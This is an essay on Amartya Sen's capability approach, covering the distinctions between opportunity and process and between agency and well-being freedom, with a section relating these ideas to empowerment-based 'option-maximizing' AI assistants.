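# Amartya Sen's Distinctions Within Freedom and the Option-Maximizing Assistant

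## Capability, freedom and the option-maximizing assistant

Amartya Sen is an Indian economist and philosopher who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in economics for his work on social choice theory, the study of how a group can reach collective judgements from its members' views and interests. He also originated the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are actually able to do and to be. The United Nations Development Programme uses the approach as an alternative to ranking countries by income per head. AI researchers have recently built assistants on a similar idea, that a machine can help a person by expanding what that person can bring about, even if it has no information about what the person wants.

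Sen holds that freedom has several parts, and that a person can gain in one while losing in another. Whether an option-maximizing assistant makes someone freer therefore depends on which part we mean.

### Functionings and capability

A functioning is something a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. A person's capability is the set of combinations of functionings from which she can choose one. The combinations matter because achieving one functioning can rule out another. A worker may earn enough to eat properly or to rent a dry room, but not to do both in the same month. Her capability then includes eating properly in a damp room and going hungry in a dry one, but not eating properly in a dry room, which she would presumably choose.

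Functionings are what people achieve, and capability is their freedom to achieve. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, illustrates the difference with Mohandas Gandhi, who fasted in protest against British rule in India. The fasting Gandhi was as undernourished as a starving famine victim. But Gandhi could have eaten and the famine victim could not, so their capabilities differed greatly, and it is the famine victim who has a claim on the rest of us for food.

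In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) extends the example by arguing that if the food is removed, Gandhi can no longer fast and can only starve. An option that a person turns down can therefore be part of what he is doing.

The political philosopher Susan Okin objected that this stretches the word "freedom" too far. She wrote that it is hard to think of good health or nourishment as freedoms unless the word covers everything that people value. Sen replies that she has confused two concepts. Being well nourished is a functioning, while the freedom is the ability to be well nourished, whether or not one uses it. That distinction seems right, but it is harder to apply in practice, because researchers can seldom observe what people could have done and have to infer it from what they did. Sen himself uses life expectancy to gauge the freedom to live long, on the ground that nearly everyone who can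 live longer chooses to. This inference works for survival but would fail for eating, as Gandhi's case shows.

### Why capability and not income, goods or satisfaction

Income is the usual measure of advantage, but it can be badly misleading. Sen cites figures for 1984 in which South Africa had a national product of 2,340 dollars per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had 360 dollars and 70 years, and China had 310 dollars and 69 years. These national averages don't show how income was distributed within each country, but they do show that people in a country several times richer can live about fifteen years less.

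In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed judging people's advantage by their "primary goods", the things that any rational person is presumed to want whatever else she wants: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Sen regards this as progress, since such goods are useful for almost any plan of life. But he objects that they are still means, and that people differ in what they can do with the same means.

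Suppose two people own identical bicycles, but only one can ride across town because the other has a disability that prevents him from riding. Sen describes this as a difference in conversion, the turning of means into functionings. Disability is the most obvious reason conversion varies, but there are others. A person with a high metabolic rate needs more food than her neighbour to be equally well nourished. Climate, disease and the quality of public health care also affect conversion, as does what other people own. Adam Smith had already observed that the clothing a person needs to appear in public without shame depends on what everyone else is wearing. In *Equality of What?*, the lecture that introduced the idea of capability, Sen (1979) accuses Rawls of "fetishism" for treating goods as if they were advantage itself, when advantage is a relationship between goods and the people who have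 them.

Rawls answered that hard cases can distract our moral perception by turning our minds to people distant from us, whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen replies that hard cases exist, and that a theory which leaves them out for fear of making a mistake may make the opposite mistake. He adds that the variation is everywhere, since everybody has a body size, a state of health and a climate to live in. Sen's argument rests mainly on this second point, because it does not depend on how common severe disability is. In a footnote to the 1987 lecture, he concedes that Rawls wanted an index for designing just institutions, and that primary goods might still serve that purpose even if they measure freedom poorly. So the bicycle case counts against primary goods as a measure of what people are free to do, but leaves open whether a government should distribute by them.

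Asking the two bicycle owners how satisfied they are could miss a disadvantage that one of them has. Sen's 1979 lecture considers a disabled man who is no unhappier than anyone else, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition or has learned to expect little. A theory that equalizes satisfaction would do nothing for him. A theory that maximizes total satisfaction could even move income away from him, if he gets less enjoyment than others do from each extra unit. Yet he still cannot get about, and most people would think this gives him a claim to help.

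The problem is more serious when people have adjusted their wishes to unfair circumstances (adaptive preferences). In an address published in The New York Review of Books, Sen discusses women in rural India who, as he describes them, typically did not envy men or long for reform. Yet comparisons of death rates, illness, hospital care and nutrition showed that they were systematically worse off than men. Sen argues that nothing in history suggests such women would fail to value more freedom once they experienced it. This prediction is probably right, but his case against using satisfaction as a measure does not depend on it, because the women could do fewer things than the men around them whether or not they minded.

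Sen still counts being happy as one valuable functioning among others, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* explains, but he rejects using it as the only measure. A drawback of his own measure is that somebody has to decide which functionings matter and how much weight each should get. Sen wants public discussion, rather than a fixed list, to settle this.

### Freedom as a means and freedom for its own sake

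People can value freedom instrumentally, for what it helps them get, or intrinsically, for its own sake. The same freedom can have both kinds of value.

Sen's best-known example of instrumental value concerns famine. He pointed out that India had suffered no famine since independence in 1947, even though its food supply per head was no better than that of several African countries where famines had occurred. He gave much of the credit to newspapers that could report starvation and opposition parties that could punish a government for it. In China, where the state controlled the press, between 16 and 30 million people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961 while disastrous policies stayed in place. If this explanation is correct, the freedom to publish and to oppose the government keeps people alive, though it may also matter to people who were never in danger of starving.

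Standard economic theory mostly accounts only for the instrumental value of freedom. It represents a shopper's freedom by her budget set, meaning all the bundles of goods she can afford, and it values that set by the bundle she picks. If everything in the shop disappeared except the bundle she was going to buy, she would, according to the theory, be exactly as well off as before.

Sen thinks this leaves something out, because choosing may itself be a valuable functioning. He suggests describing what people do together with the alternatives they had, as we already do in ordinary language when we distinguish fasting from starving. He gives the example of a man who prefers *The Times* to other newspapers. If the government bans all the others, he may well stop reading *The Times*, and this would not be irrational, because reading it by choice is a different act from reading it because no other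 newspaper is legal.

A defender of the standard theory can reply that the shopper has lost nothing that affects her real interests, and that a taste for having unused options is just one more taste. Sen does not claim to refute this reply by definition, but he insists on separating how much freedom a person has from how much that freedom contributes to her life. The shopper with one bundle left has less freedom than before. Whether this makes her life worse is a separate question, and economists who infer from her unchanged purchase that her freedom is unchanged have made a logical mistake.

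### Two divisions of freedom

Sen draws two distinctions within freedom. The first is between the opportunity aspect, which is what a person is able to achieve, and the process aspect, which is how a result comes about, including who decides and whether anyone interferes. The second is between well-being freedom, the freedom to achieve the things that make up one's own well-being, and agency freedom, the freedom to achieve whatever goals one values, whether or not they benefit oneself.

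Gandhi's fast belongs on the agency side of the second division because he gave up food for a political goal. In the abstract of his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen states that a person can be seen as someone with a well-being and as someone with goals, and that neither view can subsume the other.

The distinction between opportunity and process applies to both well-being and agency. A nurse might want treatment for her bad back and also a ban on a pesticide that is poisoning farm workers she will never meet. The treatment concerns her well-being, and the ban is one of her agency goals. Opportunity is about whether she can get the treatment and whether the ban has any chance of passing. Process is about whether she chose the treatment or her employer ordered it, and whether the ban came from a vote in which she had a say or from a decree. She might have excellent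 prospects of treatment but no say over it, or a full say in a campaign for the ban that is bound to fail.

Sen drew up a similar four-cell grid himself. According to Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development*, he divided both well-being and agency into achievement and the freedom to achieve.

### An assistant that enlarges options

A common way to build a machine that helps people is to have it infer a person's goal, usually from her actions, and then help her reach it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe in *AvE* how this goes wrong. People do not always act as the machine's model of them predicts, and sometimes their goal is not among the candidates the machine considers. The machine then helps with the wrong goal, and the person may end up worse off than without it.

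An option-maximizing assistant is an AI system trained to enlarge what a person can bring about, without inferring the person's goals. In one example from Du and colleagues, a robot operates several doors and the person wants to go through door C. A robot that infers goals wrongly guesses B, opens only that door, and leaves the person stuck. A robot that enlarges options opens both B and C. Opening A or D would add no options, because A is too small for this person to pass through and D leads to the same place as C. Like the bicycle, door A is a means that this person cannot convert into getting anywhere, so it is worth nothing to him.

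If heavy objects block a corridor, a robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could clear a path and let her walk wherever she likes. The same approach favours clearing the path, which is what Du and colleagues designed their assistant to do.

The main appeal of the option-maximizing assistant is that it cannot fail by guessing the wrong goal. In one simulation by Du and colleagues, an assistant could move four blocks that hemmed in a simulated person. An assistant that had to pick between two candidate goals succeeded every time when the true goal was one of the two. When it was not, the person reached the goal in only 55 percent of trials, because the assistant sometimes pushed a block on top of it. The option-maximizing assistant succeeded every time without a list of goals, but it took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 for the assistant whose two candidates included the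 true goal. Du and colleagues therefore recommend guessing when the possible goals are few and known.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a programming assistant to write the predictable stretches of code and stop where the program could continue in several ways, so that the programmer makes the decision. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time and later deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study was small, and Sen's argument about satisfaction is a reason to give the deletions more weight than the stated preferences.

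That argument also gives a second reason to favor such assistants, which holds even when a system infers goals correctly. A system that learns a person's goals from her conduct will learn modest goals from someone who has stopped hoping for more, and will then help her only with the little she has taught herself to want. An assistant that widens her options does not limit its help to those goals.

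Still, what these assistants maximize is less like capability than it looks. They typically use a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much difference a person's own actions can make to what happens next. Heitzig and Potham (2026), who take inspiration from Sen, object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that this measure has no clear interpretation as the capability to attain goals. They propose one based on the wide range of goals a person might have. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. Their system forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, but it would still need a model of how people behave given each possible goal.

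A deeper gap is that an assistant that only counts the different outcomes a person can bring about does not weigh their value. Sen thinks nobody can avoid weighing functionings against one another, because capability concerns the lives people have reason to value. A large range of outcomes also doesn't show whether the person had any say in how the assistant rearranged her surroundings, or whether the range includes the goals she holds for other people's sake. It is therefore unclear which of Sen's freedoms such an assistant enlarges, and whether it might enlarge one by reducing another.

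## The opportunity to achieve and the process of choosing

Sen gives his clearest illustration of the difference between opportunity and process in his 2005 essay on human rights. An invented woman called Natasha decides that she would like to go out for the evening. Sen stipulates that going out poses no particular danger, and that she has reflected critically and judged it the ideal thing to do, so anyone who interferes with her cannot claim to be protecting her or to know her mind better than she does.

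If Natasha simply goes out, she gets the evening she wants by her own decision, so both aspects of her freedom are intact.

Now suppose that some authoritarian guardians of society think it improper for her to go out, so they force her to stay indoors. They violate both aspects of her freedom, because she no longer makes the decision and she would not have chosen the evening they impose.

Suppose instead that the guardians order her to leave the house when she was going to leave anyway, and she spends the evening much as she had planned. The order still violates the process aspect of her freedom as directly as confinement would, because the guardians would have forced her out if she had wanted to stay. It damages her opportunities much less. Sen allows that it may still damage them somewhat, because a plausible account of opportunity can include having alternatives and being able to choose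 freely among them.

In the last variant, the guardians make her stay at home and polish other people's shoes. Sen contrasts this with the case where they order her to go out. The guardians dictate what she does in both cases, so the cases differ mainly in opportunity, because she wanted to go out and would hate polishing shoes. He does not compare shoe polishing with simple confinement, but it is presumably worse in both opportunity and process. A woman confined to her house can still read or telephone a friend. If the guardians set her to work, they take away those options and make more of her decisions for her.

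Going out freely and going out under orders lead to the same evening, so whatever is wrong with the ordered outing must lie in how it came about. Anyone who judges only by what people end up doing would have to conclude that nothing is wrong with it.

They also show that we need different information to assess the two aspects. We can't tell how badly an order damages Natasha's opportunities until we know what she wants to do, since a woman who loved polishing shoes would lose much less. According to Harvard Law School's summary of *Rationality and Freedom*, the 2002 book that includes his Arrow Lectures on freedom, Sen holds that nobody can assess freedom without considering a person's reasoned preferences and valuations. But we need to know much less about Natasha's tastes to see that the guardians have made a decision for her.

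### Why opportunity and not achievement

Some critics think opportunity is the wrong thing to measure. The philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen have argued for attending to the functionings that people actually achieve. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen interprets their view as resting on the idea that a life consists of what really happens, not what could have happened if the person had had different inclinations.

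Sen answers that choosing is itself part of a life. Besides Gandhi's fast, he gives two cases where the difference between freedom and achievement matters. An immigrant may have a strong claim to be free to keep up the worship or poetry of the country she left, but this doesn't mean she should keep them up if she doesn't want to. And if a government offers basic health care and an adult turns it down with full knowledge, her untreated illness is a less urgent social concern than if she had never been offered care.

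The health care case is persuasive about adults who know what they are refusing, but less so about everyone else. Gasper and van Staveren (2003), in *Development as Freedom*, an article that takes its main title from Sen's 1999 book, point out that we want to know how healthy a girl is, not only whether she has the potential to be healthy. Sen himself accepts a practical reason for looking at achievements, especially when judging equality between men and women. If we doubt that people have an opportunity, evidence that they have used it is reassuring. For example, if hardly any women vote, an official's assurance that they are free to vote is weak evidence that they are.

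### Deciding for oneself and immunity from interference

The process aspect has two parts, deciding for oneself and being immune from interference by others. Natasha loses both when the guardians give her orders, but a person can lose one and keep the other. A driver whom the police stop and search every time she crosses town decides where to go and always gets there, but she is not immune from interference. A woman whose husband plans every holiday without consulting her does not decide for herself, though he has hardly interfered with her if he would happily give way to plans of her own.

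Both ideas appear in Sen's discussion of process in *The Idea of Justice*. He writes that we may want to make sure other people's constraints are not forcing us into some state. He also says that a man whom thugs have dragged from his house cannot decide for himself what to do.

This helps to explain an old dispute about markets. In *Markets and Freedoms* (1993), Sen proposes to reassess competitive markets by what they contribute to individual freedom and where they fall short in promoting it. He notes that defenders of markets often use the language of freedom, as Milton and Rose Friedman did when they claimed that markets make people "free to choose". This is quite plausible as a claim about process, because buyers and sellers make their own decisions and, if the law protects them from theft and coercion, nobody interferes. But someone with no savings and no marketable skill can enjoy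 both parts of the process aspect and still be able to achieve very little, which is the reverse of Natasha's position on the ordered outing.

The source of an obstacle matters to the process of choosing, but it need not matter to the opportunity to achieve. In the address published in The New York Review of Books, Sen imagines being unable to walk in a park, either because he is disabled or because thugs would beat him up. He misses the same walk in both cases, but only the thugs violate his negative freedom, which is freedom from interference by others.

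Sen adds that, on his interpretation, every violation of negative freedom is also a failure of positive freedom (roughly, what a person is able to do), but not the reverse. The park example fits this claim. The ordered outing is harder to reconcile with it, because the guardians interfere with Natasha and she still does what she wanted to do. His claim holds there only if the things she is no longer able to do include choosing for herself or taking the alternatives the guardians closed off.

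Immunity also requires more than an evening without interference. Suppose Natasha's guardians could order her indoors whenever they liked, but happen to be feeling indulgent. Nobody interferes with her, but she can go out only because they allow it. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, hold that she is unfree simply because others could interfere with her at will. None of the variants of Natasha's evening covers this case. It seems to belong under the process aspect, since she decides what to do and has the same options that evening as a woman without guardians.

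### Why capability leaves out process

Capability is well suited to measuring opportunity, but Sen denies that it can do the same for process. He argues that capabilities are characteristics of individual advantage, so they don't tell us enough about whether procedures are fair or whether citizens are free to use fair ones. A court that sentences a man without a proper trial may violate his human rights regardless of what a fair trial would have decided.

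Sen admits that his main example is rather harsh. Given equal care, women tend to live longer than men. If we cared only about capabilities, and in particular about giving everyone an equal capability to live long, we would have an argument for giving men more medical attention than women to make up for men's natural handicap. Sen thinks that giving women less care than men for the same health problems would clearly violate a requirement of fair process, and that this requirement could sensibly override the aim of equal lifespans. If he is right, we could not tell what makes the policy wrong from even a complete record of how long people can live.

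A defender of capability could reply that the policy shortens women's lives, so anyone who cares about how much capability people have, as well as how equally they share it, already has a reason to object. This reply isn't decisive, because the extra care might add more years to men's lives than the policy takes from women's. Still, the case separates process from opportunity less clearly than Natasha's does, since the unfair process also changes what people can achieve.

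We can improve Sen's example by holding lifespans fixed. We can imagine two countries where men and women all live to 80 on average. In one, the hospitals treat everyone alike, but a disease that mostly strikes women cancels out their natural advantage in lifespan. The other has no such disease, but its hospitals give women lower priority. Men and women have the same capability to live long in both countries, yet women have a complaint only against the hospitals in the second. This version avoids any worry about total years of life, and it supports Sen's conclusion better than his own example does.

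Sen accordingly gives capability a limited place in a theory of justice. Rawls's theory gives priority to basic liberties, requires that positions and offices be open to all, and regulates the distribution of advantages by the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Sen would replace primary goods with capability in the difference principle and leave the rest of the theory to considerations of liberty and fair procedure. People often credit him with a "capability-based theory of justice". He says this could be true only in the way that one might call Britain "England", naming the whole after one principal part.

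Gasper and van Staveren are less generous about how Sen handles the life expectancy of women. They think he treats the limits of capability as relatively minor qualifications to an emphasis he still considers valid. This may be fair to the 1999 book, but not to the 2005 essay, in which Sen says outright that the capability framework cannot adequately analyse human rights to important process freedoms.

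### Results and how they came about

If process matters separately, a description of what happened has to include it. Sen calls the end result alone the culmination outcome. The comprehensive outcome is the result together with the way it came about, including the actions, people and procedures involved.

Sen gives the example of a party guest who would like to be assigned a very comfortable chair but doesn't want to race the other guests to it. The culmination outcome, sitting in that chair, is the same either way. An economist who records only culmination outcomes will see him prefer the comfortable chair to a hard one when the host offers it, but prefer the hard one when he would have to race, and may conclude that his preferences are inconsistent. If we use comprehensive outcomes, which include how he got the chair, he has a consistent ranking. Being offered the comfortable chair comes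 first, taking a hard chair without a race second, and grabbing the comfortable chair third, and each time he picks the highest-ranked outcome available.

The act of choosing can therefore matter to someone who is still maximizing. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen gives two reasons. People's preferences can be sensitive to the process of choice, including the identity of the chooser, and people may have to choose before they have finished making up their minds. The identity of the chooser separates Natasha's free outing from the ordered one. Both have the same culmination outcome, that she is out for the evening, but she made the decision in the first and the guardians made it in the second.

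Comprehensive outcomes can also include who is responsible for what. In the Bhagavad Gita, part of the Indian epic *Mahabharata*, the warrior Arjuna hesitates before a battle that his adviser Krishna says he has a duty to fight. Commentators commonly take Arjuna to be judging actions entirely by their consequences. Sen thinks this is misleading if consequences are just culmination outcomes. Arjuna is troubled by the scale of the killing, but also by two things a casualty list would omit: he would do much of the killing himself, and he would be killing relatives he loves.

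Sen also argues that people need not all value a comprehensive outcome in the same way, because they play different parts in it. Othello, for example, cannot view Desdemona's death as other people do, because he killed her.

### Whether process is just another opportunity

If an outcome includes how it came about, losing the freedom to choose for oneself can also be described as a loss of opportunity. Sen gives the example of Kim, who wants to spend his Sunday at home. If thugs drag him out and dump him in a gutter, he loses both the opportunity to stay home and the freedom to decide for himself. If they instead threaten to punish him severely for leaving the house, he stays home as he had planned, but he loses the opportunity to do so by free choice.

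The threat doesn't reduce Kim's opportunities on a narrow view, where all that matters is whether he ends up doing what he would have chosen. Sen finds a broader view more plausible, where an opportunity is a chance to achieve a comprehensive outcome. On this view, Kim can still stay at home but can't freely choose to, so his opportunities have shrunk, though less than if he were in the gutter.

This seems right about Kim, but it combines two different losses. The first is that he can no longer go for a walk or change his mind. We can recognize this loss without mentioning comprehensive outcomes, by looking at everything Kim could do and not only at what he does, though how to compare one set of options with another is a further problem. The second is that he can no longer stay at home by his own choice. Here his opportunities do depend on how the result came about, but this loss of opportunity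 is the same as the loss of process, so recording it under both headings counts the same wrong twice.

Perhaps we could drop the process heading and record everything under opportunity. This would work for much of what Natasha loses. We could add "going out by her own decision" to the list of things she might achieve, and the guardians' order would remove it. Similarly, we could treat the lifespan case by adding "receiving the same care as a man with the same illness" to the list of women's capabilities.

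When we add up a person's opportunities, a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Suppose the guardians order Natasha out of the house but give her a ticket to a concert she could never have afforded. Her opportunities for the evening may now be better than before, even after we subtract the value to her of deciding for herself. Most people would still think the guardians were wrong to order her out, but the total doesn't reflect that objection. We could make it do so by giving her own decision so much weight that nothing could compensate for its loss, but that would amount to treating process separately again. Sen claims only that process has an importance of its own, not that it must always take priority.

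Fairness between people is also hard to count as an opportunity, because it depends on how one group is treated compared with another. Hospitals that neglect women could make their treatment equal by neglecting men just as badly. This would remove one objection to their procedures, but no woman would live longer or receive more care, so it would be odd to say that women's opportunities had grown.

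The process of choosing can also matter when the person herself wouldn't miss it. Natasha might find decisions tedious and, on reflection, not care who makes this one. If we weigh her opportunities by what she has reason to value, the order to go out may then not reduce them. The process is still open to objection because the guardians never asked her.

A comprehensive outcome can still include facts about process. A world in which guardians order Natasha out differs from one in which she leaves freely, and we can judge it to be worse even if nobody has fewer opportunities. On this reading, Sen is consistent when he includes processes in the outcomes by which he judges a society and still denies that capability can account for them. But he also links capability to comprehensive opportunities, and the more of the process he includes in a person's opportunities, the harder it becomes to say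 which of her losses fall under the process aspect.

### Whether Sen stretches the word "freedom"

Susan Okin's objection that Sen overextends the concept of freedom is partly about this kind of blurring. Sen replies that only the ability to be well nourished is a freedom. This corrects a misreading but doesn't explain why we should call that ability a freedom. A farmer who can't get enough to eat because her harvest failed lacks an ability, but one might doubt that she is unfree in the way Natasha is when the guardians lock her in.

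Sen concedes that there is much room for argument over how widely to use the term. He favours the wide use because it directs attention to why people are destitute. He says that older writing on poverty dwelt on idleness, although people have starved and suffered because they had no alternative.

The philosopher Bernard Williams, whom Gasper and van Staveren quote, makes the objection more precise. He argues that we already have a concept of ability, and that if freedom is just another name for it, we lose sight of why we wanted the word. On his account, people developed a political concept of freedom to object to constraints that other people had imposed or had culpably failed to remove. This is narrower than Sen's usage, but perhaps less so than it seems. Williams would also count the farmer's hunger as a matter of liberty if a government could have relieved it and chose not to, and many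 of the famines Sen writes about were of this kind.

Gasper and van Staveren accept positive freedom as such. They cite Gerald MacCallum's analysis, in which every statement about freedom has the form "agent X is free from constraint Y to do or become Z". That formula includes both a constraint and something worth doing, so nobody can dismiss the ability to do things as an illegitimate addition to the idea of freedom. But they argue that Sen's 1999 book overextends the notion and does not elaborate it enough.

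They argue that Sen's concept of freedom is overextended because he describes the absence of ignorance, the absence of illness and survival all as freedoms. They add that he no longer highlights the difference between the value of acting autonomously and the value of the opportunities that such action may provide. This goes too far as a criticism of Sen's work as a whole, since he had investigated opportunity and process in the Arrow Lectures, and Natasha's case, which he published two years after their article, separates the two very clearly. The criticism applies better to the broad view of opportunity that he later took in Kim's case.

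They add that some freedoms are bad. A merchant who makes a fortune by hoarding grain in a shortage is exercising a freedom, and so is someone who pollutes a river or buys political influence. Sen can answer that he cares only about freedoms that people have reason to value. But then we have to decide what to protect by looking at those reasons, not at whether something is a freedom.

Gasper and van Staveren argue that Sen says too little about what people need to use their freedom. In everyday speech, a capability is usually a skill or an aptitude, which they call S-capability. Sen means an option that a person can attain, which they call O-capability. They write that women may be free to join a credit programme but not do so because they lack the self-confidence to engage in business. They also report Sebastian Silva Leander's suggestion that Sen should distinguish more clearly between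 having attainable options and being able to make independent, well-reasoned choices.

This is the more serious charge, because it concerns process as well as opportunity. Even if nobody interferes with these women and the decision whether to join is formally theirs, they need confidence and judgement to decide for themselves, and other people don't supply these merely by not interfering. Natasha's case can't show this, because Sen stipulates that she has reflected critically and knows what she wants.

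Gasper and van Staveren would use the word "capability" more and "freedom" less, and would count freedom as one family of values alongside justice and caring. They observe that someone whose parents have just died will benefit more from friends who comfort him than from freedom of choice. They acknowledge that Sen accepts other values, so part of the dispute is about vocabulary. The vocabulary still matters, because a government that takes a medical decision away from its citizens and improves their health could say it had expanded their freedom to live long, without mentioning the decision it took away.

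## Freedom to pursue one's goals and freedom to achieve well-being

Natasha wants to go out for her own enjoyment, so the guardians who keep her indoors both frustrate her wishes and spoil her evening. Either harm can occur without the other, because people often want things that will do them no good, and some want things that will greatly reduce their well-being, as Gandhi did when he fasted.

In his Dewey Lectures, published in 1985, Sen treats a person both as an agent, who has goals, loyalties and obligations and acts on them, and as someone whose own life can go well or badly. *Las nociones de agencia, bienestar y libertad* (Bellido Flores, 2024) quotes his description of the agent as "a doer and a judge". When we consider the same person's well-being, we see her as a beneficiary whose interests and advantages we have to take into account.

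Sen's lectures examine moral principles by the kinds of information they take into account, so his claim that neither view can subsume the other is partly about information. A utilitarian, for instance, judges a situation only by how much utility people have, which usually means their happiness or the satisfaction of their desires. She must therefore judge two situations alike if everyone's utility is the same in both, whatever else differs. If Sen is right, a principle that takes into account only facts about well-being leaves out something important, and so does one that takes into account only facts about whether people achieve their goals.

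### Why neither view contains the other

Agency does not reduce to well-being, because people can pursue goals for reasons other than making themselves better off. Sen accepts that the two are connected, since failing to achieve a goal can be frustrating even when the goal has nothing to do with one's own well-being, and frustration makes one's life worse. A man who gives his savings to a famine appeal feels that he has done right, and he might have felt guilty if he had kept the money. But he usually feels satisfied because he thinks that feeding the hungry matters, whatever he feels about it. If he wanted only the feeling, he would lose nothing by giving to a swindler who convinced him that the food had arrived. The satisfaction may also be too small to make up for the loss of his savings.

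Sen holds that agency doesn't contain well-being, and that we have to consider well-being directly rather than rely on information about agency. This is harder to see, because agency covers goals of any kind, and nearly everyone's goals include their own health and comfort. A full record of how far someone had achieved her goals would apparently tell us about her well-being too.

One reason is that a person's goals reflect her well-being only to the extent that she cares about it. A widow might think her own comfort unimportant and want only that her sons prosper. If they do, she has achieved nearly all her goals, though she may be cold and underfed. She resembles the women in rural India whose wishes had adjusted to their circumstances, but her wishes may come from love for her sons rather than from low expectations. People can also benefit from things that were never among their goals,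 as when a water company removes a contaminant that its customers have never heard of. Babies, too, have well-being, although they have no considered goals.

The two aspects are still connected. Hicks (2004), in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being*, argues that illiteracy or bad health lowers a person's well-being and also leaves her less able to bring about whatever else she values. He adds that women's agency benefits other people, especially the women's children. Sen insists only that the distinction is significant, and denies that we could analyse either aspect without the other.

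### One person in four cells

We can assess both a person's agency and her well-being by what she achieves and by what she is free to achieve, which gives four concepts. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, defines agency achievement as realizing the goals and values that a person chooses and has reason to pursue, and well-being achievement as the quality of the life she is living. Agency freedom and well-being freedom are her freedom to achieve each of these.

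The nurse who wants treatment for her bad back and a ban on a pesticide can illustrate all four. Suppose a clinic offers her its only opening for a treatment that would keep her at home for six weeks. The legislature will hold its hearings on the pesticide during those weeks, and her testimony might persuade it to pass the ban. She decides to testify, the ban passes, and her back gets worse.

| | Her well-being | All the goals she values |
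|---|---|---|
| **Freedom** | Well-being freedom: she could have had the treatment and recovered | Agency freedom: she could have pursued either the treatment or the ban, with good prospects in each case |
| **Achievement** | Well-being achievement: she is in more pain than before | Agency achievement: the ban has passed, which she wanted most, but she has not recovered, which she also wanted |

Her back matters to both her agency and her well-being because her own health is one of her goals. The two assessments still differ, since the ban counts only as an achievement of agency and the pain counts for more in assessing her well-being than it did in her decision.

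If we looked only at the nurse's well-being, we would see a woman with a bad back and could not distinguish her from a colleague whose employer had refused her leave for treatment. If we also considered well-being freedom, we would learn that the nurse could have recovered and the colleague could not. But we still wouldn't know why the nurse turned down the treatment, or that she got something she cared about more. If we looked only at her agency, we would count the spring as a success and give little weight to her pain.

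### When a new power makes someone worse off

The two freedoms can move in opposite directions. In an example from the Dewey Lectures, which Bellido Flores discusses in detail, a woman is sitting by a river and enjoying a sandwich. Hundreds of kilometres away, a man who can't swim is drowning in another river. She would help him if she could reach him.

Sen then changes one detail, so that the man is drowning right in front of her. She can now save him, and Sen says that this increases her agency freedom in an important way. She jumps into the icy water and rescues him. She thinks she has used her freedom well, and that things are better than if she had done nothing. But her well-being has quite possibly fallen. Sen allows that she may enjoy saving a life, but he assumes, to bring out the contrast, that she ends up worse off on balance.

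So far, the example shows that greater agency freedom can lead to lower well-being through a person's own choice, even if she cares a good deal about her well-being. Sen also makes the stronger claim that her well-being *freedom* has fallen. She could stay on the bank and finish her sandwich, but she no longer has the option of an untroubled lunch, because she would be anxious while a man drowned in front of her. As an agent, she has gained overall, since she values the chance to save him more than the lunch she has lost, but in terms of her well-being she has only lost.

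One objection to this stronger claim is that two things change when the man appears in front of her. She becomes able to save him, and she has to watch him drown if she doesn't. If she couldn't swim, she would still lose her peace of mind, even though she had no power to save him. So perhaps the sight of the drowning man, rather than the power to save him, reduces her well-being freedom.

But the power alone can do some of the damage. A witness who can't help will be distressed, while one who could have helped and didn't will also have to live with having let the man die. Once the picnicker is able to save him, she can no longer stay on the bank with a clear conscience. Acquiring a useful skill has the same effect on anyone who takes her obligations seriously. A doctor on holiday, for example, can't ignore a stranger's heart attack as easily as the other guests can.

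If the legislature had cancelled its hearings, the nurse would have gone to the clinic and recovered. She would have had less agency freedom and more well-being, but the same well-being freedom, since the treatment was available to her all along. A benefactor who cared only about her back would therefore have had a reason to get the hearings cancelled, though most people would think he had wronged her if he did.

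Bellido Flores describes a novelist with asthma who believes that he can write only while smoking. After long reflection, he follows his doctor's advice and stops, which improves his health but ends his vocation. She points out that his well-being might still fall, because losing his work could make him depressed. He has given up an achievement but kept the freedom to pursue it, since nobody prevents him from smoking. He would lose some agency freedom if the government banned tobacco.

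Extra options can also make people worse off without any conflict between agency and well-being. Keleher imagines having to decide how the post office collects, routes and delivers each of her letters. These countless new decisions would make her life worse. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen suggests that people who call such a change an increase in freedom may be overlooking the lost option of leading "a peaceful and unbothered life". Keleher wouldn't value the new decisions, so she would lose as an agent too. The picnicker's case is a real conflict because she does value her new opportunity.

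### Goals that a person has reason to value

Other people can often judge someone's well-being without asking about her wider goals. A doctor can see that a child is undernourished, and a neighbour can see that a man is lonely. People may disagree about how much each functioning matters, but Sen thinks they can still make many comparisons. If one person is healthier, better educated and happier in her work than another, and is at no disadvantage elsewhere, we can say her life is going better without settling how much health matters compared with education. If each is ahead in some respects, we may have to leave the two unranked.

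Unlike well-being freedom, agency freedom is not tied to a particular goal. Sen describes it as the freedom to achieve whatever the person, as a responsible agent, decides she should achieve, and he calls this feature "open conditionality". To judge how much of it she has, we need to know her aims, allegiances, obligations and conception of the good. For example, a law that allows citizens to sponsor refugees gives much agency freedom to a woman who has long wanted to help them, but may give none to a neighbour who has no such wish.

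Sen does not count everything a person happens to want as one of her agency goals. He writes that she needs to assess her aims and allegiances carefully, and he often adds that people should have *reason* to value what they pursue. In *The Standard of Living*, a pair of lectures from 1985, he draws a distinction between valuing something and desiring it that helps explain this condition. It makes sense to say that one desires a thing because one values it, but it would be odd to say that one values it because one desires it. He directs this point at economists who assess a person's standard of living by the satisfaction of her desires, but it applies equally well to agency. A smoker who wishes he were rid of his craving desires a cigarette without valuing it, so the shop that sells him one satisfies a desire but doesn't help him achieve anything he has reason to pursue.

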